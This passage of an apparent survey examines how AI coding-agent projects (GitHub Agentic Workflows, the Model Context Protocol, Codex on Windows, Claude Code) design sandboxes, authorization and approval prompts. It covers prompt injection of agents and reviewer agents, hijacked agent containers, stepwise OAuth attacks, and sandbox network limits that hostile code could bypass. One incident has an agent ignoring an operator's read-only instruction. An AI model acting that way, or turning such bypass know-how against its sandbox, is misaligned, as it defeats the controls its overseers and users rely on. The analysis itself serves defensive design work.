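PitCrew's index marks record 4 as superseded, but record 4's rules for Android emulators remain in force, according to record 5. Record 5 is now also partly outdated. It bars privileged job containers, but PitCrew's *Security Boundaries* describes a later option that gives trusted jobs a private Docker service with blanket privileges, and warns that this is "not a security sandbox". The index still lists record 5 as accepted, without qualification.

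Headjack, a tool that runs coding agents in isolated environments, is an example of a less careful reversal. Its developers first chose Apple's container software because each agent would run in its own virtual machine. They rejected Docker partly because its containers share the host's kernel, and because an agent that needed to run Docker inside its container would need privileges that weaken isolation. The superseded version of *ADR 002* explains that they replaced Apple's software with Docker and Podman, a similar tool, so that Headjack works on more platforms. It does not mention the protection they gave up or how they now deal with their earlier objections.

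They also edited the old reasoning. A comparison with Headjack's earlier copy shows that they added two lines to the list of options they had originally considered, one about Docker's wide availability on macOS and the other about Headjack's new support for it. The developers preserved the record "for historical context", but a reader who saw only the later copy could think that Docker's availability on macOS had been part of the original comparison. None of the six records listed in Headjack's index is a replacement that argues for the new design.

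### GitHub's assumption that the container is compromised

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on GitHub's automation service, where they can respond to bug reports or propose code changes unsupervised. GitHub sets out the threat model in one document, *Security Architecture*. The adversary may take over an untrusted component, such as the agent's container, and make it do anything its privileges allow. The adversary may also try to read or corrupt other components, communicate through unintended channels, misuse permitted channels, or confuse the software that controls the workflow.

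GitHub also lists the components that must remain secure, including the virtual machine's kernel, the container software and three privileged containers. These containers run the firewall, a proxy for requests to the language model, and a gateway that starts the agent's tools. GitHub treats attacks on hardware and cryptography as out of scope, along with covert and side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing.

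GitHub assumes that an attacker may control everything inside the agent's container, so it keeps access tokens out of the container and gives the agent only read access to the repository. When the agent tries to open a pull request, the system stores the request until the agent has finished. Fixed filters then check whether the workflow allows that kind of action, whether the agent has exceeded a limit (three pull requests, for example) and whether the text contains secrets. A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If the request passes, a separate job with write access opens the pull request.

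The second agent reads text that a hijacked agent may have written, so it is exposed to prompt injection too. The fixed filters and the lack of write access limit the harm if it fails.

Claude-sandbox gives its agent a token and asks the user to limit what the token can do. Part of the difference from GitHub's design comes from how people use the two products. A developer at a keyboard wants the agent to push code immediately, while an unattended workflow can wait for a check. GitHub's proxy keeps the language model's key away from the agent, but GitHub warns that the proxy does not separately authenticate arbitrary code already running in the agent's container. Such code might use the key without seeing it.

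The threat model is better than most of the decision records at showing the conditions under which a protection fails, because GitHub describes the failures that each layer cannot contain. The threat model is less useful for reconstructing how the design developed. *Under the hood*, a GitHub article from March 2026, describes mounting the virtual machine's whole file system read-only and covering selected folders with empty ones. The architecture document instead describes mounting a subset of system folders read-only, with the home directory writable. The two designs expose different files, and GitHub doesn't explain the difference in either text.

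### Incidents, dissent and measurements

These projects explain their choices well, and most also explain the drawbacks and the options they rejected. They are less consistent in explaining what prompted a decision. In the June record, the claude-sandbox maintainers refer to "the incident that motivates this", but describe only what a hijacked session could do to laboratory devices. They give no date or sequence of events, so a reader cannot tell whether the incident happened or was hypothetical.

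Decision records can include incidents. The *ADR* (2026) for scitex-agent-container, a tool for running agents in containers, begins with an agent that ignored an operator's instruction to work in read-only mode. The developers concluded that "Prompt-level guardrails are not a security mechanism". They also admitted that their tool had inherited defaults meant for convenience in scientific computing, which gave agents access to the user's home directory. They made stricter isolation the default and kept the old behavior as an option.

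Disagreement is harder to find in these records. In May, the claude-sandbox maintainers cited two issues that proposed network filtering, but did not repeat the arguments for it or name anyone who had made them. A reader has to open the issues to learn whether anyone had warned about internal devices. The PitCrew and Headjack records list rejected options, but not whether anyone on the team preferred them. Nygard's advice to write the context section in a neutral tone may contribute, because it is easier to write neutrally about an option than about a colleague who still wants it.

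When these projects report measurements, they are mostly of convenience. Headjack's developers measured a startup time of about 0.9 seconds for Apple's containers and gave 10 to 60 seconds for one alternative, but compared the strength of isolation without measuring it. Claude-sandbox comes closer to measuring security, with an 18-part self-test and attempts to break the network block from inside. These tests show whether particular controls work, but not how often an attack on the agent would succeed with and without them, which Bai and colleagues measured when they compared harnesses. PitCrew's records on the build service end with conditions that would confirm the decision, such as BuildKit refusing a client without the right certificate, but don't report whether the tests passed.

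## The Model Context Protocol's repeated changes to its authorization rules

Decision records seldom show disagreement, but engineers from several companies argued in public over the rules of the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Between March 2025 and July 2026, its maintainers published four versions of its authorization rules, which determine how an agent gets permission to use an outside service. In each revision, they stopped trusting a party they had largely trusted in the previous version.

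### The protocol and the parts of OAuth it uses

An agent's harness contains a client for the protocol, which sends requests to servers that offer tools, such as a company's file store or a travel-booking service. Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits.

A tool server on the user's own machine normally reads its passwords or keys from its settings, but a server on the internet has to check what each user has allowed. The protocol does this with OAuth, an established standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account with another service without sharing their password.

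OAuth uses two kinds of server. The authorization server asks the user for approval in a web browser, which then brings a one-time code back to the client. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which the authorization server issues and the client attaches to its requests as proof of permission. Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, calls the authorization server the "token factory". The resource server holds the files or tools and accepts requests that carry a valid token.

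The authorization server must first identify the program requesting access. During client registration, the program supplies its name and the web address the browser should return to after approval, and it receives a client ID.

### March 2025: tool servers issue their own tokens

Under the first Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization rules, dated 26 March, the client looked for an authorization server at the tool server's own web address. If a company already had a login service, the tool server could send the user there, but the tool server then had to get a token from the login service, store it, and issue its own token to the client. It also had to keep the two tokens linked and check that the first was still valid before accepting the second.

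A note in the rules did allow a separate authorization server. Parecki argued on 3 April that the method for finding it made this almost meaningless, because a client that looks only at the tool server's address will find only what the tool server offers. Parecki proposed that the tool server publish a short file naming the authorization server it uses.

Parecki works on identity standards at Okta, which sells login services, and had promoted the standard for that file. Both gave Parecki reason to want this outcome, but anyone can check the technical point against the March text. Den Delimarsky, a developer who had tried to connect tool servers to GitHub and to Microsoft's Entra ID, made a more practical complaint in den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, writing that most developers are not security experts, yet the rules required them to build parts of OAuth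 from scratch. The danger at this stage was that honest developers would write faulty token services.

### The April 2025 pull request

*Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*, which Delimarsky posted on 7 April as localden (2025), proposed that tool servers stop issuing tokens and rely by default on an external identity provider, a service such as Entra ID or Okta that manages logins. The proposal would break existing code, and its supporters had tested it only in prototypes.

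One argument was over whether to require a field called "resource", which the client uses to tell the authorization server which tool server a token is for. A reviewer, nbarbettini, questioned the requirement because OAuth treats the field as optional and many authorization servers ignore it. Delimarsky replied with a scenario that another contributor, will-bartlett, had raised elsewhere. A user connects an agent to Google's tool server and to an unofficial Spotify tool server run by an attacker. The Spotify server responds to a request by demanding a token for Google Drive. Without a check, the client would get the token from Google and send it to the attacker. The field would let Google see that the token was for the Spotify server and refuse to issue it.

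Nbarbettini accepted the scenario and suggested two other defenses. The client could show the user which server was requesting a login and where, or tool servers could declare their authorization servers in advance. Another reviewer pointed out that an authorization server that doesn't recognize the field will usually ignore it and issue the token anyway. That reviewer proposed that clients by default accept only authorization servers at the same web domain as the tool server, a rule borrowed from web browsers. The reviewer admitted this would greatly limit how people could set up tool servers, but thought it the safest choice. A third commenter objected that the rule would shut out anyone who relied on a provider such as Okta.

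The maintainers made the field mandatory for clients, although this defense also depends on authorization servers supporting it. They left out the same-domain rule, which was stricter and which clients could have enforced alone, but which would have conflicted with the proposal's purpose of letting developers use somebody else's login service.

On 23 April a maintainer, dsp-ant, closed the pull request because a shorter version had been merged as pull request 338. Most of the proposal became the next version of the rules, although anyone who looked only at the label "Closed" would conclude that it had failed.

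### June 2025: a token for one server

Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules of 18 June, a tool server is a resource server. It publishes the file that Parecki had recommended and accepts only tokens issued for it. The client must name the tool server whenever it requests a token.

Delimarsky explained the threat in den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*. An attacker sets up a server at traveI.example.com, with a capital I replacing the final l in "travel", and copies the real travel service's public file. A user who pastes in the false address sees the genuine login page and approves. The client passes the resulting token to the impostor, which uses it to get the user's data from the real service. The real service will reject the token if it names the impostor's address.

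Delimarsky conceded that this was a "best-effort" defense. An authorization server that ignores the field may issue an ordinary token for the real service, in which case the attack still works. The latest version of the rules, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), still states that the field helps only if the authorization server supports it. The weakness that reviewers identified in April 2025 therefore remained more than a year later, though the maintainers acknowledge it openly.

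### The confused deputy and the ban on passing tokens through

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority for the attacker's benefit. In the protocol, the deputy is a tool server that acts as a go-between for another company's service. It uses a single client ID with that company, whichever agent is connected to it, but lets any agent register with the go-between itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on such a server:

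1. The user approves the go-between at the other company's site, which stores a cookie in the browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the go-between, gives the attacker's own web address as the return address, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The other company's site recognizes the go-between's ID and the cookie, so it skips the approval page.
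4. The go-between sends a one-time code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the other company's service as that user.

The March rules permitted everything this attack needs. They let tool servers route logins through another company and strongly recommended open registration. They required servers to check return addresses, but that check does not stop an attacker who has registered the address. They also included the advice to "Consider security implications of token chaining" without describing any. The maintainers had not written down that the design depended on the user seeing an approval page for each new client.

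The rules now require a go-between server to show its own approval page before it sends the user onward, naming the client, the permissions it wants and the return address. In April 2025, Parecki had praised PayPal's tool server for having no pages of its own and sending users directly to PayPal's ordinary login. A server built that way has no page where it can ask for the extra approval. This did not necessarily leave PayPal's server open to attack, which would depend on whether it allowed open registration and whether PayPal's site remembered earlier approvals.

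The maintainers also banned token passthrough, in which a tool server accepts a token without checking that the token was meant for that server, then forwards it to another service. They called the practice an "anti-pattern" in the June 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025). A tool server that needs data from another service must obtain a separate token as that service's client.

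The maintainers give several reasons. Forwarded tokens can bypass usage limits and monitoring that depend on knowing whom a token is for. The second service's logs may show the wrong source for a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the tokens found there on the others. Finally, a server that only forwards requests today may need its own security controls later.

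### November 2025: identifying an unknown agent

The first rules recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself automatically with each authorization server it encounters. Agents need something like this because their developers can't know in advance which tools users will connect. But the engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), said hardly anyone had used dynamic registration before the protocol required it.

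Parecki had explained in April why companies avoided letting programs register themselves. The registration address has to be open to anyone, and there is no record of who made each program. Google, by contrast, requires a developer to sign in before creating a client. Companies also had to store the registrations, and developers in GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* looked forward to no longer maintaining a database of them.

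*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed in July that a client use a web address as its ID. The authorization server fetches a file from that address and reads the client's name and permitted return addresses. Every copy of an application can share one file, and an attacker can't easily pose as the application without control of its website. "If you trust example.com, you trust the client," Parecki (2025) wrote when the change came into force on 25 November. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers recommended this method in the November rules and kept dynamic registration only as an option for older systems.

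The maintainers acknowledge two weaknesses in the new method. Programs on a user's computer often have the browser send the authorization code to an address on that computer, so a hostile program there can present a genuine application's ID and receive the code. The authorization server also now fetches an address supplied by a stranger, who could point it at a machine on the company's internal network.

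### July 2026: checking which authorization server replied

An agent may use many tool servers, each with its own authorization server. In a mix-up attack, an attacker runs one of those authorization servers and causes the client to confuse it with an honest one. The user approves access at the honest server, but the client sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker. Earlier rules focused mainly on dishonest tool servers and clients.

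The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules of 28 July require the client to record the chosen authorization server's identity before opening the browser. When the reply arrives through the browser, the client compares that identity with the "iss" (issuer) field in the reply. If the two differ, the client must not send the authorization code anywhere.

How well this works again depends on the authorization server, because the rules only recommend that it include the field. If the server neither includes the field nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without a check. Dissanayaka (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the requirement "slams the door" on the attack, which is too strong while that exception exists. The maintainers expect to make the field mandatory in a later version. They may have allowed the exception because requiring the field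 immediately would have cut clients off from every authorization server that had not yet been updated.

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the check under "Minor changes", which shows that a change's position in release notes may not reflect its security value. The maintainers also prohibited clients from reusing credentials from one authorization server with another, and formally deprecated dynamic registration. Under their new policy, a deprecated feature stays in the protocol for at least a year, so dynamic registration will remain in use for some time.

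### One request under the first and latest rules

Dissanayaka uses the example of a user asking a desktop assistant to fetch a presentation for the board from the company's file store, which the assistant has never contacted before. The table shows how that request proceeds under both sets of rules, assuming the company already has its own login service that supports the newer features.

| Stage | March 2025 | July 2026 |
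|---|---|---|
| First contact | The file server refuses the request because it carries no token | The file server refuses the request, and says where to find its public file and which permission the request needs |
| Finding the authorization server | The assistant looks at the file server's own web address | The assistant reads the public file, which names the company's login service, and notes that service's identity |
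| Identifying the assistant | The assistant registers with the file server and receives an ID | The assistant gives a web address as its ID, and the login service fetches its details from there |
| Approval | The file server sends the user to the login service, which returns a token to the file server | The assistant sends the user to the login service and asks for read access to the file server only |
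| Issuing the token | The file server stores the login service's token and issues another to the assistant | The assistant checks which service replied, then gets a token from it |
| Fetching the presentation | The file server checks the token it issued | The file server checks that the token is meant for it |

The difference matters most if someone breaks into the file server. Under the first rules, the attacker could find a stored login-service token for every connected user. Under the latest rules, the file server doesn't need to store these tokens, and the ones it receives from assistants should not work anywhere else. It may still hold separate tokens for services it depends on, such as a storage provider.

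The latest rules also add a procedure for missing permissions, which the March rules lacked. If the assistant later tries to delete a file, the server refuses and names the missing permission, and the assistant can then ask the user to approve it.

Neither version protects the user if the assistant follows hidden instructions in the presentation, because the assistant's next request will carry a valid token. Dissanayaka says that even when a grant is valid, OAuth "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it". The user approves a kind of access once, and the agent may use it hundreds of times in ways the user did not foresee.

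### The objection that the rules are too heavy for companies

The dispute over passthrough began in the April 2025 pull request. A commenter called johnlanni, whose organization hosts tool servers based on services in Alibaba Cloud's marketplace, objected to a draft rule that clients must not hold tokens for third-party services. Under that rule, users would have to store their tokens with the hosting company, where an attacker might steal them. Johnlanni thought it safer for the client to keep the token and pass it through the server when needed, and asked the maintainers to soften "MUST NOT" to "SHOULD NOT". Another commenter agreed. Delimarsky replied that protecting a tool server and giving it access to other services were separate problems. That was a fair reason to write separate rules, but it did not address the risk that stored tokens could be stolen.

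The maintainers later adopted a mechanism that lets a tool server send the user to a web page to approve access to another service. The developer peteski22 argues in *MCP's Identity Crisis* that this doesn't suit companies. Scheduled jobs have no user who can open a browser, and company networks often block both employees and internal servers from reaching outside login pages. Each tool server would also have to manage logins, renew tokens and store them securely. Peteski22 wants clients to be able to send a token for the other service with each request, and the tool server would check the token and forward it. Peteski22 says commercial gateways already work this way, and asks why anyone would trust a tool server with a user's confidential data but not with a token.

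One answer is that a token can give access to much more than the data in a single request. A tool server with a token for a whole file store can read and leak any document in it, not only the one it was sent. The short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that peteski22 has in mind would reduce this extra access but not remove it.

Some of peteski22's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Peteski22 cites tool servers from Grafana, GitHub and Stripe as proof that even official products can't follow the guidance, because each starts with a fixed key in its settings. But these servers run on the user's own machine, and under the rules, such servers should get their credentials that way. The examples do support the narrower complaint that a server with one fixed key can't properly serve many users. Peteski22 also says that the maintainers took no action on issue 195, but Delimarsky names it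 as one of two issues behind the April proposal. The maintainers adopted the part of issue 195 about how a server indicates where a client should log in, but not the part about clients supplying their own tokens.

Other critics objected to the approval step itself. *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*, a post on the software vendor Solo.io's website, argues that a company already knows who its employees are and wants to decide by policy which agents can reach which systems, rather than leave that decision to each employee. The post recommends a gateway, so its description of the problem has a commercial purpose, but Parecki had made much the same criticism in April 2025.

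The maintainers accepted this objection. In May 2025, Parecki (2025) described a design in which the company's identity provider takes part in the token exchange and an administrator sets the policy. Employees see no approval pages, and their approved applications connect automatically when they first log in. SEP-990, a proposal for such controls, is now final. SlashID, a security vendor, dates the stable version of the resulting extension to 18 June 2026. The drawback of connecting automatically is that an agent can have access to a service before the employee has any use for it.

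The ban on passthrough stayed in place. A message that Brossard (2026) forwarded in *Spec Proposal* shows that a rival proposal to handle authorization in a gateway was still receiving comments in March 2026.

### What the public process preserves

The Model Context Protocol (2026) team's May announcement of the July 2026 changes is a typical company-style account. It describes the issuer check as a "low-cost mitigation" and tells developers what to do, but doesn't name anyone who disagreed or mention any rejected options. In the April 2025 pull request, nbarbettini doubted the mandatory field, johnlanni wanted a weaker ban, and someone proposed a same-domain rule, and others explained why they opposed it. Reviewers also told the maintainers in April that authorization servers might ignore the field, so the maintainers must have known this in June 2025.

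Even so, some of the reasoning was not visible in the pull request. When closing it, the maintainer dsp-ant mentioned that a few people had been dividing up the work "in the background". Will-bartlett's scenario came from a different discussion, and Delimarsky's formatting changes led GitHub to mark some of nbarbettini's comments as outdated.

The formal proposals that began in July 2025 are easier to follow but show less of the conflict. Every entry in the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals is either final or accepted. The index does not include SEP-1299, in which Dick Hardt, a co-author of OAuth 2.1, proposed moving all login work to the tool server and having clients sign their messages, according to the Solo.io post. Its absence does not show that the maintainers rejected it, because the index also omits SEP-837 and SEP-2352, both of which are part of the July 2026 rules.

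Developers keep proposing that tool servers issue tokens. In the June 2026 pull request *scope OAuth to resource server, not authorization server*, soyuka, a developer of the protocol's PHP development kit, wrote a decision record to turn away contributions that would make the kit an authorization server. The largest of these contributions ran to about 3,400 lines. Soyuka thought a written rule would not be enough, because the kit already passed requests on to authorization servers and so looked like an unfinished one. In the same pull request, soyuka also rewrote the documentation to explain that the kit never creates, signs or stores tokens. A contributor agreed with the decision and offered to close the 3,400-line proposal.

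## OpenAI's Codex on Windows: the designs that were rejected

The rejected designs for the Model Context Protocol are on record because people argued about them in public. Outsiders usually don't learn about designs that a company rejects internally, but OpenAI disclosed some of its own for Codex on Windows. In May 2026, the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen listed three Windows mechanisms that the team had considered and rejected, and described a working prototype that the team had replaced, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

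When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or turn on Full Access mode, which let Codex do anything they could do themselves. Constant prompts waste time and make careless approval more likely, while Full Access removes supervision. On macOS and Linux, Codex could read almost any file but write only in the project folder, and it had no internet access unless the user allowed it. Those operating systems supply tools that enforce such limits on any program, but Windows had no close equivalent.

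Wiesen leaves out a third choice. Windows can run Linux programs through a feature called WSL, and OpenAI's *Sandboxing* documentation recommended running Codex in WSL or a Docker container. Until mid-November 2025, Codex prompted Windows users to install WSL. WSL suited developers who already used Linux tools, but probably not people building Windows software.

### Three mechanisms the team turned down

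AppContainer is the Windows sandbox for applications. An application declares in advance what it needs, and Windows blocks the rest. Wiesen liked that the operating system enforced the limits. But a coding agent may start a shell, Git, Python, a package manager or almost any other program, and nobody can list beforehand what they will all need.

Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop that is deleted when the session ends. It can run far more kinds of software than AppContainer, and Wiesen considered its isolation much stronger. However, Codex has to work on the user's own files with the user's own tools, which are outside the virtual machine. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so some customers could not have used it.

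The last candidate was integrity labels, which Windows uses to rank programs and files by trust level. A program with a low label can't write to a file with a higher one. The team could have given both Codex and the project folder low labels without administrator rights. But then every other program with a low label, which marks it as less trusted, could also have written to the project.

Integrity labels were the only design the team rejected on safety grounds. It rejected AppContainer and Windows Sandbox, both strong forms of isolation, because they would have got in the way of ordinary work, and some customers couldn't have run Windows Sandbox at all. This choice is defensible because a user who finds a sandbox unworkable can switch to Full Access and have no protection. Wiesen doesn't make that argument explicitly, but it explains why usefulness counted for so much in a decision about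 security.

### A prototype with advisory network limits

The team then built its own sandbox, and wanted it to work without elevation, the Windows term for giving a program administrator rights.

To confine file writes, the team used the permission list that Windows keeps for each folder. The list normally names people and groups, but software can also create an identity that belongs to nobody. Codex created one called "sandbox-write" and gave it permission to write in the project folder and any other folders the user had chosen. It then launched each command with a write-restricted token. Under such a token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a short list attached to the token have permission. Codex put "sandbox-write" on that list, so a command could change files in the project but not the user's personal documents, where "sandbox-write" had no permission.

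That short list also had to include "Everyone", the Windows group that covers all users, so any folder that let everyone write stayed writable from inside the sandbox. *Sandbox & approvals*, the documentation that accompanied the first version on 30 October 2025, stated this limit and called the sandbox "highly experimental". Developers added explicit blocks for such folders in November. OpenAI's *Windows* documentation still warns that the sandbox can't fully protect a folder whose permissions are too broad. Wiesen includes "Everyone" in the token's list but doesn't mention the problem.

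The network limits were much weaker. Changing the Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights, so Codex relied on environment variables, settings that a program can read when it starts. These directed web traffic to an address where nothing would answer. Codex also placed dummy versions of some networking tools ahead of the real ones. Git commands and package installers would then fail, and the user would have to approve any that needed the internet.

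Wiesen calls the prototype's network protection "only advisory" because nothing forced a program to follow the settings. Harmless programs with their own networking code would ignore them by accident. Hostile programs could ignore them on purpose, even though Wiesen's stated reason for limiting the network was to stop malicious code from sending data out.

The project was fairly open about the prototype's state. In *Windows Sandbox Status*, it reported that 37 of 42 tests passed, described the most serious failures and asked security-minded Windows users for help. Wiesen gives no test results for either design.

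### Giving up the rule against administrator rights

Wiesen lists other drawbacks of the prototype. Setup could be slow because Windows may need a long time to change the permissions on a large project, and later rule changes could be just as slow. Wiesen accepted these drawbacks as part of having a custom sandbox, but did not accept the problem with the network, which is covered in a section headed "Network suppression is too important".

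Enforcing the network limits mattered partly because Codex could read almost any file on the computer, though Wiesen doesn't spell this out. If the limits were only advisory, a hostile command could read a private file and upload it.

The team wanted a firewall rule that covered only the agent's commands, but Windows could not apply a rule to the invented identity. A rule for a particular program would have missed the other programs that Codex started, or blocked Python for the user as well as the agent. A rule for a particular user would have cut off the real user, because the prototype ran commands under that person's account. Blocking the port for secure web traffic would also have affected more than the agent. The commands therefore needed their own account, and setting up the accounts and firewall rules required administrator rights.

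Running without administrator rights had been a goal "from the beginning", and it had shaped the whole prototype. Wiesen later calls it a constraint that the team "relaxed". The team had been willing to accept poor network protection to spare users an administrator prompt, but now added the prompt so that the operating system would enforce the network block.

During setup, the new version creates two Windows accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. The firewall blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account but doesn't restrict the online one. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) explains that the online account runs commands when the user's settings grant network access. Codex encrypts the passwords for both accounts and stores them where neither account can read them. A separate setup program does the work that needs administrator rights, so the main program can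 keep running with ordinary ones. The team had to write a small program to start commands from inside the new accounts, because Windows did not reliably allow the main program to do so with a restricted token.

| | Prototype | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Account that runs commands | The user's own | One of two accounts that Codex creates |
| Limit on file writes | Write-restricted token | Write-restricted token |
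| Limit on network access | Settings that programs can ignore | Firewall rule |
| Administrator rights | Not needed | Needed for setup |
| Status in May 2026 | Fallback | Preferred |

The team never fully abandoned the prototype. OpenAI's *Windows* documentation calls it "unelevated" and offers it to people who can't complete the stronger setup. The setup can fail because some companies don't let employees create local accounts or change the firewall, and others block the new accounts from logging in. Codex can switch these users to the unelevated sandbox, but OpenAI says its network isolation is weaker and advises them to ask their IT department for help.

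The team rejected Windows Sandbox partly because people with the Home edition could not run it. The administrator requirement instead created a problem for people who don't control their own computers, including many employees. In February 2026, developers began counting separately how many users canceled the administrator prompt. OpenAI did not publish the figure with Wiesen's account, so outsiders can't tell how many people still depend on network limits the team judged too weak.

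### The account compared with the project's records

Wiesen presents the three rejections as an evaluation that the team completed before designing its own sandbox. The first pull request, *Windows Sandbox* (iceweasel-oai, 2025), suggests a less orderly start. The developer opened it on 7 October as "Add Windows AppContainer sandbox helper", renamed it three weeks later and merged it on 30 October. Its documentation still described a token "derived from an AppContainer profile", although the pull request describes a restricted-token sandbox. The developers had probably begun with AppContainer, changed the design and left the old wording in place. If so, their objection to AppContainer came partly from trying to use it, which would make the objection more credible than one based on analysis alone.

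The same pull request contains one human review. The reviewer approved the change after looking only at code outside the sandbox component, "as requested". Someone may have reviewed the sandbox itself elsewhere, but the public discussion doesn't show it.

Wiesen's description of the prototype also includes later improvements, such as protection for a project folder called ".agents". The repository's history shows that a developer added this protection on Windows on 17 February 2026, after noticing that only the macOS and Linux versions had it. By then the redesign was already the default. The description also omits another early flaw. The first version kept a file identifying the sandbox's invented identities inside the project folder, where a sandboxed command could alter it. A developer moved the file in November. Claude-sandbox's maintainers had to make much the same correction when they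 moved their tool's settings out of the agent's reach.

The redesign caused a new problem. By default, one Windows account can't read another's profile folder, so the new sandbox accounts couldn't open many files that the user could. The setup program therefore gave them read access to the user's whole profile folder. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, reports an error if other accounts can read a user's private keys, and users found their remote logins had stopped working. Gadget Hacks, a technology news site, also reported complaints from users who traced problems with the Vivaldi browser and the craft program Cricut Design Space to the changed permissions.

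Wiesen described the prototype's effect on permissions as "not particularly invasive" because it involved only an invented identity that no other software used. That reasoning did not apply to the redesign, which gave permissions to real accounts. The redesign also depended on other programs tolerating the extra access, an assumption Wiesen's account does not mention.

Developers fixed the problem in stages. *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs* (2026), dated 26 February, excluded ten folders. The developers cited only the conflict with OpenSSH, but several of the folders commonly hold credentials for cloud services and other tools, so they may also have been thinking about theft. On 19 April, efrazer-oai (2026), in *windows-sandbox-rs*, described an accompanying change that stopped granting access to the whole profile folder, a grant the developer called "the broadest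 bad grant". A further change excluded any folder that the user's SSH settings pointed to, whatever its name. Wiesen's account, which appeared more than three weeks later, still lists the whole profile folder among those the setup makes readable and mentions neither the broken logins nor the fixes.

The firewall didn't fully solve the network problem either, because some users want an agent to reach a few approved sites, as OpenAI does for its own staff. Codex can send traffic through a proxy that checks each destination, but this works only if programs can't bypass the proxy. According to the release notes for version 0.118.0, which NewReleases reproduced around the start of April, Windows could now enforce proxy-only access through the operating system "instead of relying on environment variables alone". The weakness that had prompted the redesign therefore remained for this kind of limited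 access until after the Windows app launched in March.

Users also found that Codex could still need administrator rights after the first setup. In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a person without administrator rights on Windows 11 Home reported that a routine refresh required them. The fallback failed too, and commands worked again only in version 0.137.0, two versions later. *Codex is useless, keeps asking to set up Agent sandbox* described endless setup prompts after an update. In August, *Codex Desktop for Windows* reported a failure that stopped even a simple read command. Codex wrote that report and disclosed this at the top, so readers know to treat its diagnosis with more caution than the error it quotes.

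These posts can't show how common the failures were. In the two that describe the fault in detail, Codex ran nothing when the sandbox failed, which is safer than running commands without protection. But this gives a user with work to finish a strong reason to turn on Full Access, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

### AppContainer returns

On 2 June 2026, about three weeks after Wiesen's account, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). With MXC, a developer states what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits. The announcement included a statement from Wiesen about combining MXC with Codex.

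In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) examined MXC's source code and found that its default Windows mode builds on AppContainer. MXC meets part of Wiesen's objection, because the software that launches a command can supply a new list of permitted folders each time. AppContainer also gives a sandboxed program an identity that a firewall rule can target, and Holmwood found code in MXC that uses the identity this way. The Codex team had looked for the same ability in its own tokens and not found it. Wiesen doesn't say whether the team reconsidered AppContainer after accepting the need for administrator rights, when this advantage would have mattered more.

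The rejection still looks reasonable for 2025. In the notes published with MXC's code, Microsoft called MXC an early preview and told developers not to treat it as a security boundary. Some of the policies MXC generated were "overly permissive", which is consistent with Wiesen's view that it is hard to specify what a developer's tools need. Microsoft also said that MXC could not yet filter individual internet hosts on Windows, despite the code Holmwood had found. MXC requires a recent version of Windows 11, so it can't yet replace the older sandboxes for everyone.

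OpenAI began adding MXC to Codex in September 2026. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a summary of that developer's work, shows that the option to prefer MXC is off by default and that the developers now call both earlier sandboxes "legacy". Codex skips the old setup prompts when a user selects MXC, so the original goal of avoiding administrator rights may become practical again.

The change weakens network protection because MXC can't block connections between a sandboxed command and other programs on the same computer. When Codex manages network access through its proxy, it normally blocks these connections by default, along with connections to machines on a private network. Under MXC, it allows local connections by default and skips the extra checks on private addresses, although the proxy's rules about permitted sites still apply. If a user has explicitly asked for the block, Codex rejects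 the configuration. Codex's developers chose the looser default three months after claude-sandbox's maintainers had tightened theirs.

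## Claude Code: from asking the user to automatic review

At first, Codex users on Windows had to approve nearly every command or turn off their protection. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code had much the same choice when it launched in 2025. Anthropic added a sandbox that October, introduced an optional automatic reviewer in March 2026, and made it the default in August. The company explained its reasons as it went, so readers can trace how one safety argument changed over several versions.

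### Approval prompts and the attentive user

Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide to good practice from soon after the tool's launch, describes the original approach, which Anthropic called "deliberately conservative". Claude Code asked permission for any action that might modify the user's system, including file writes, many shell commands and calls to outside tools. Users could allowlist tools they trusted or turn off every check with a setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions", which Anthropic advised them to use in a container without internet access.

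Such a rule protects a user who reads and understands each request. In its May 2026 retrospective, Anthropic wrote that prompts were workable because the average Claude Code user is a developer who can read shell commands and judge their risks. Anthropic didn't make that argument in the 2025 guide, so the argument may partly reflect hindsight. Neither document presents the user's attention as a condition of the original design. In the guide, Anthropic even suggested opening three or four copies of a project, running Claude in each, and cycling through them to answer permission requests, which makes it harder to read each request carefully.

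Anthropic later reported that approval fatigue appeared "within weeks". People clicked "approve" out of habit, as in the "fly-by approval" that van Heesch and colleagues describe. The habit is hard to detect from outside because a careless approval of a harmless command looks the same as a careful one. Prompts nevertheless remained the default for more than a year.

### October 2025: a sandbox to replace most prompts

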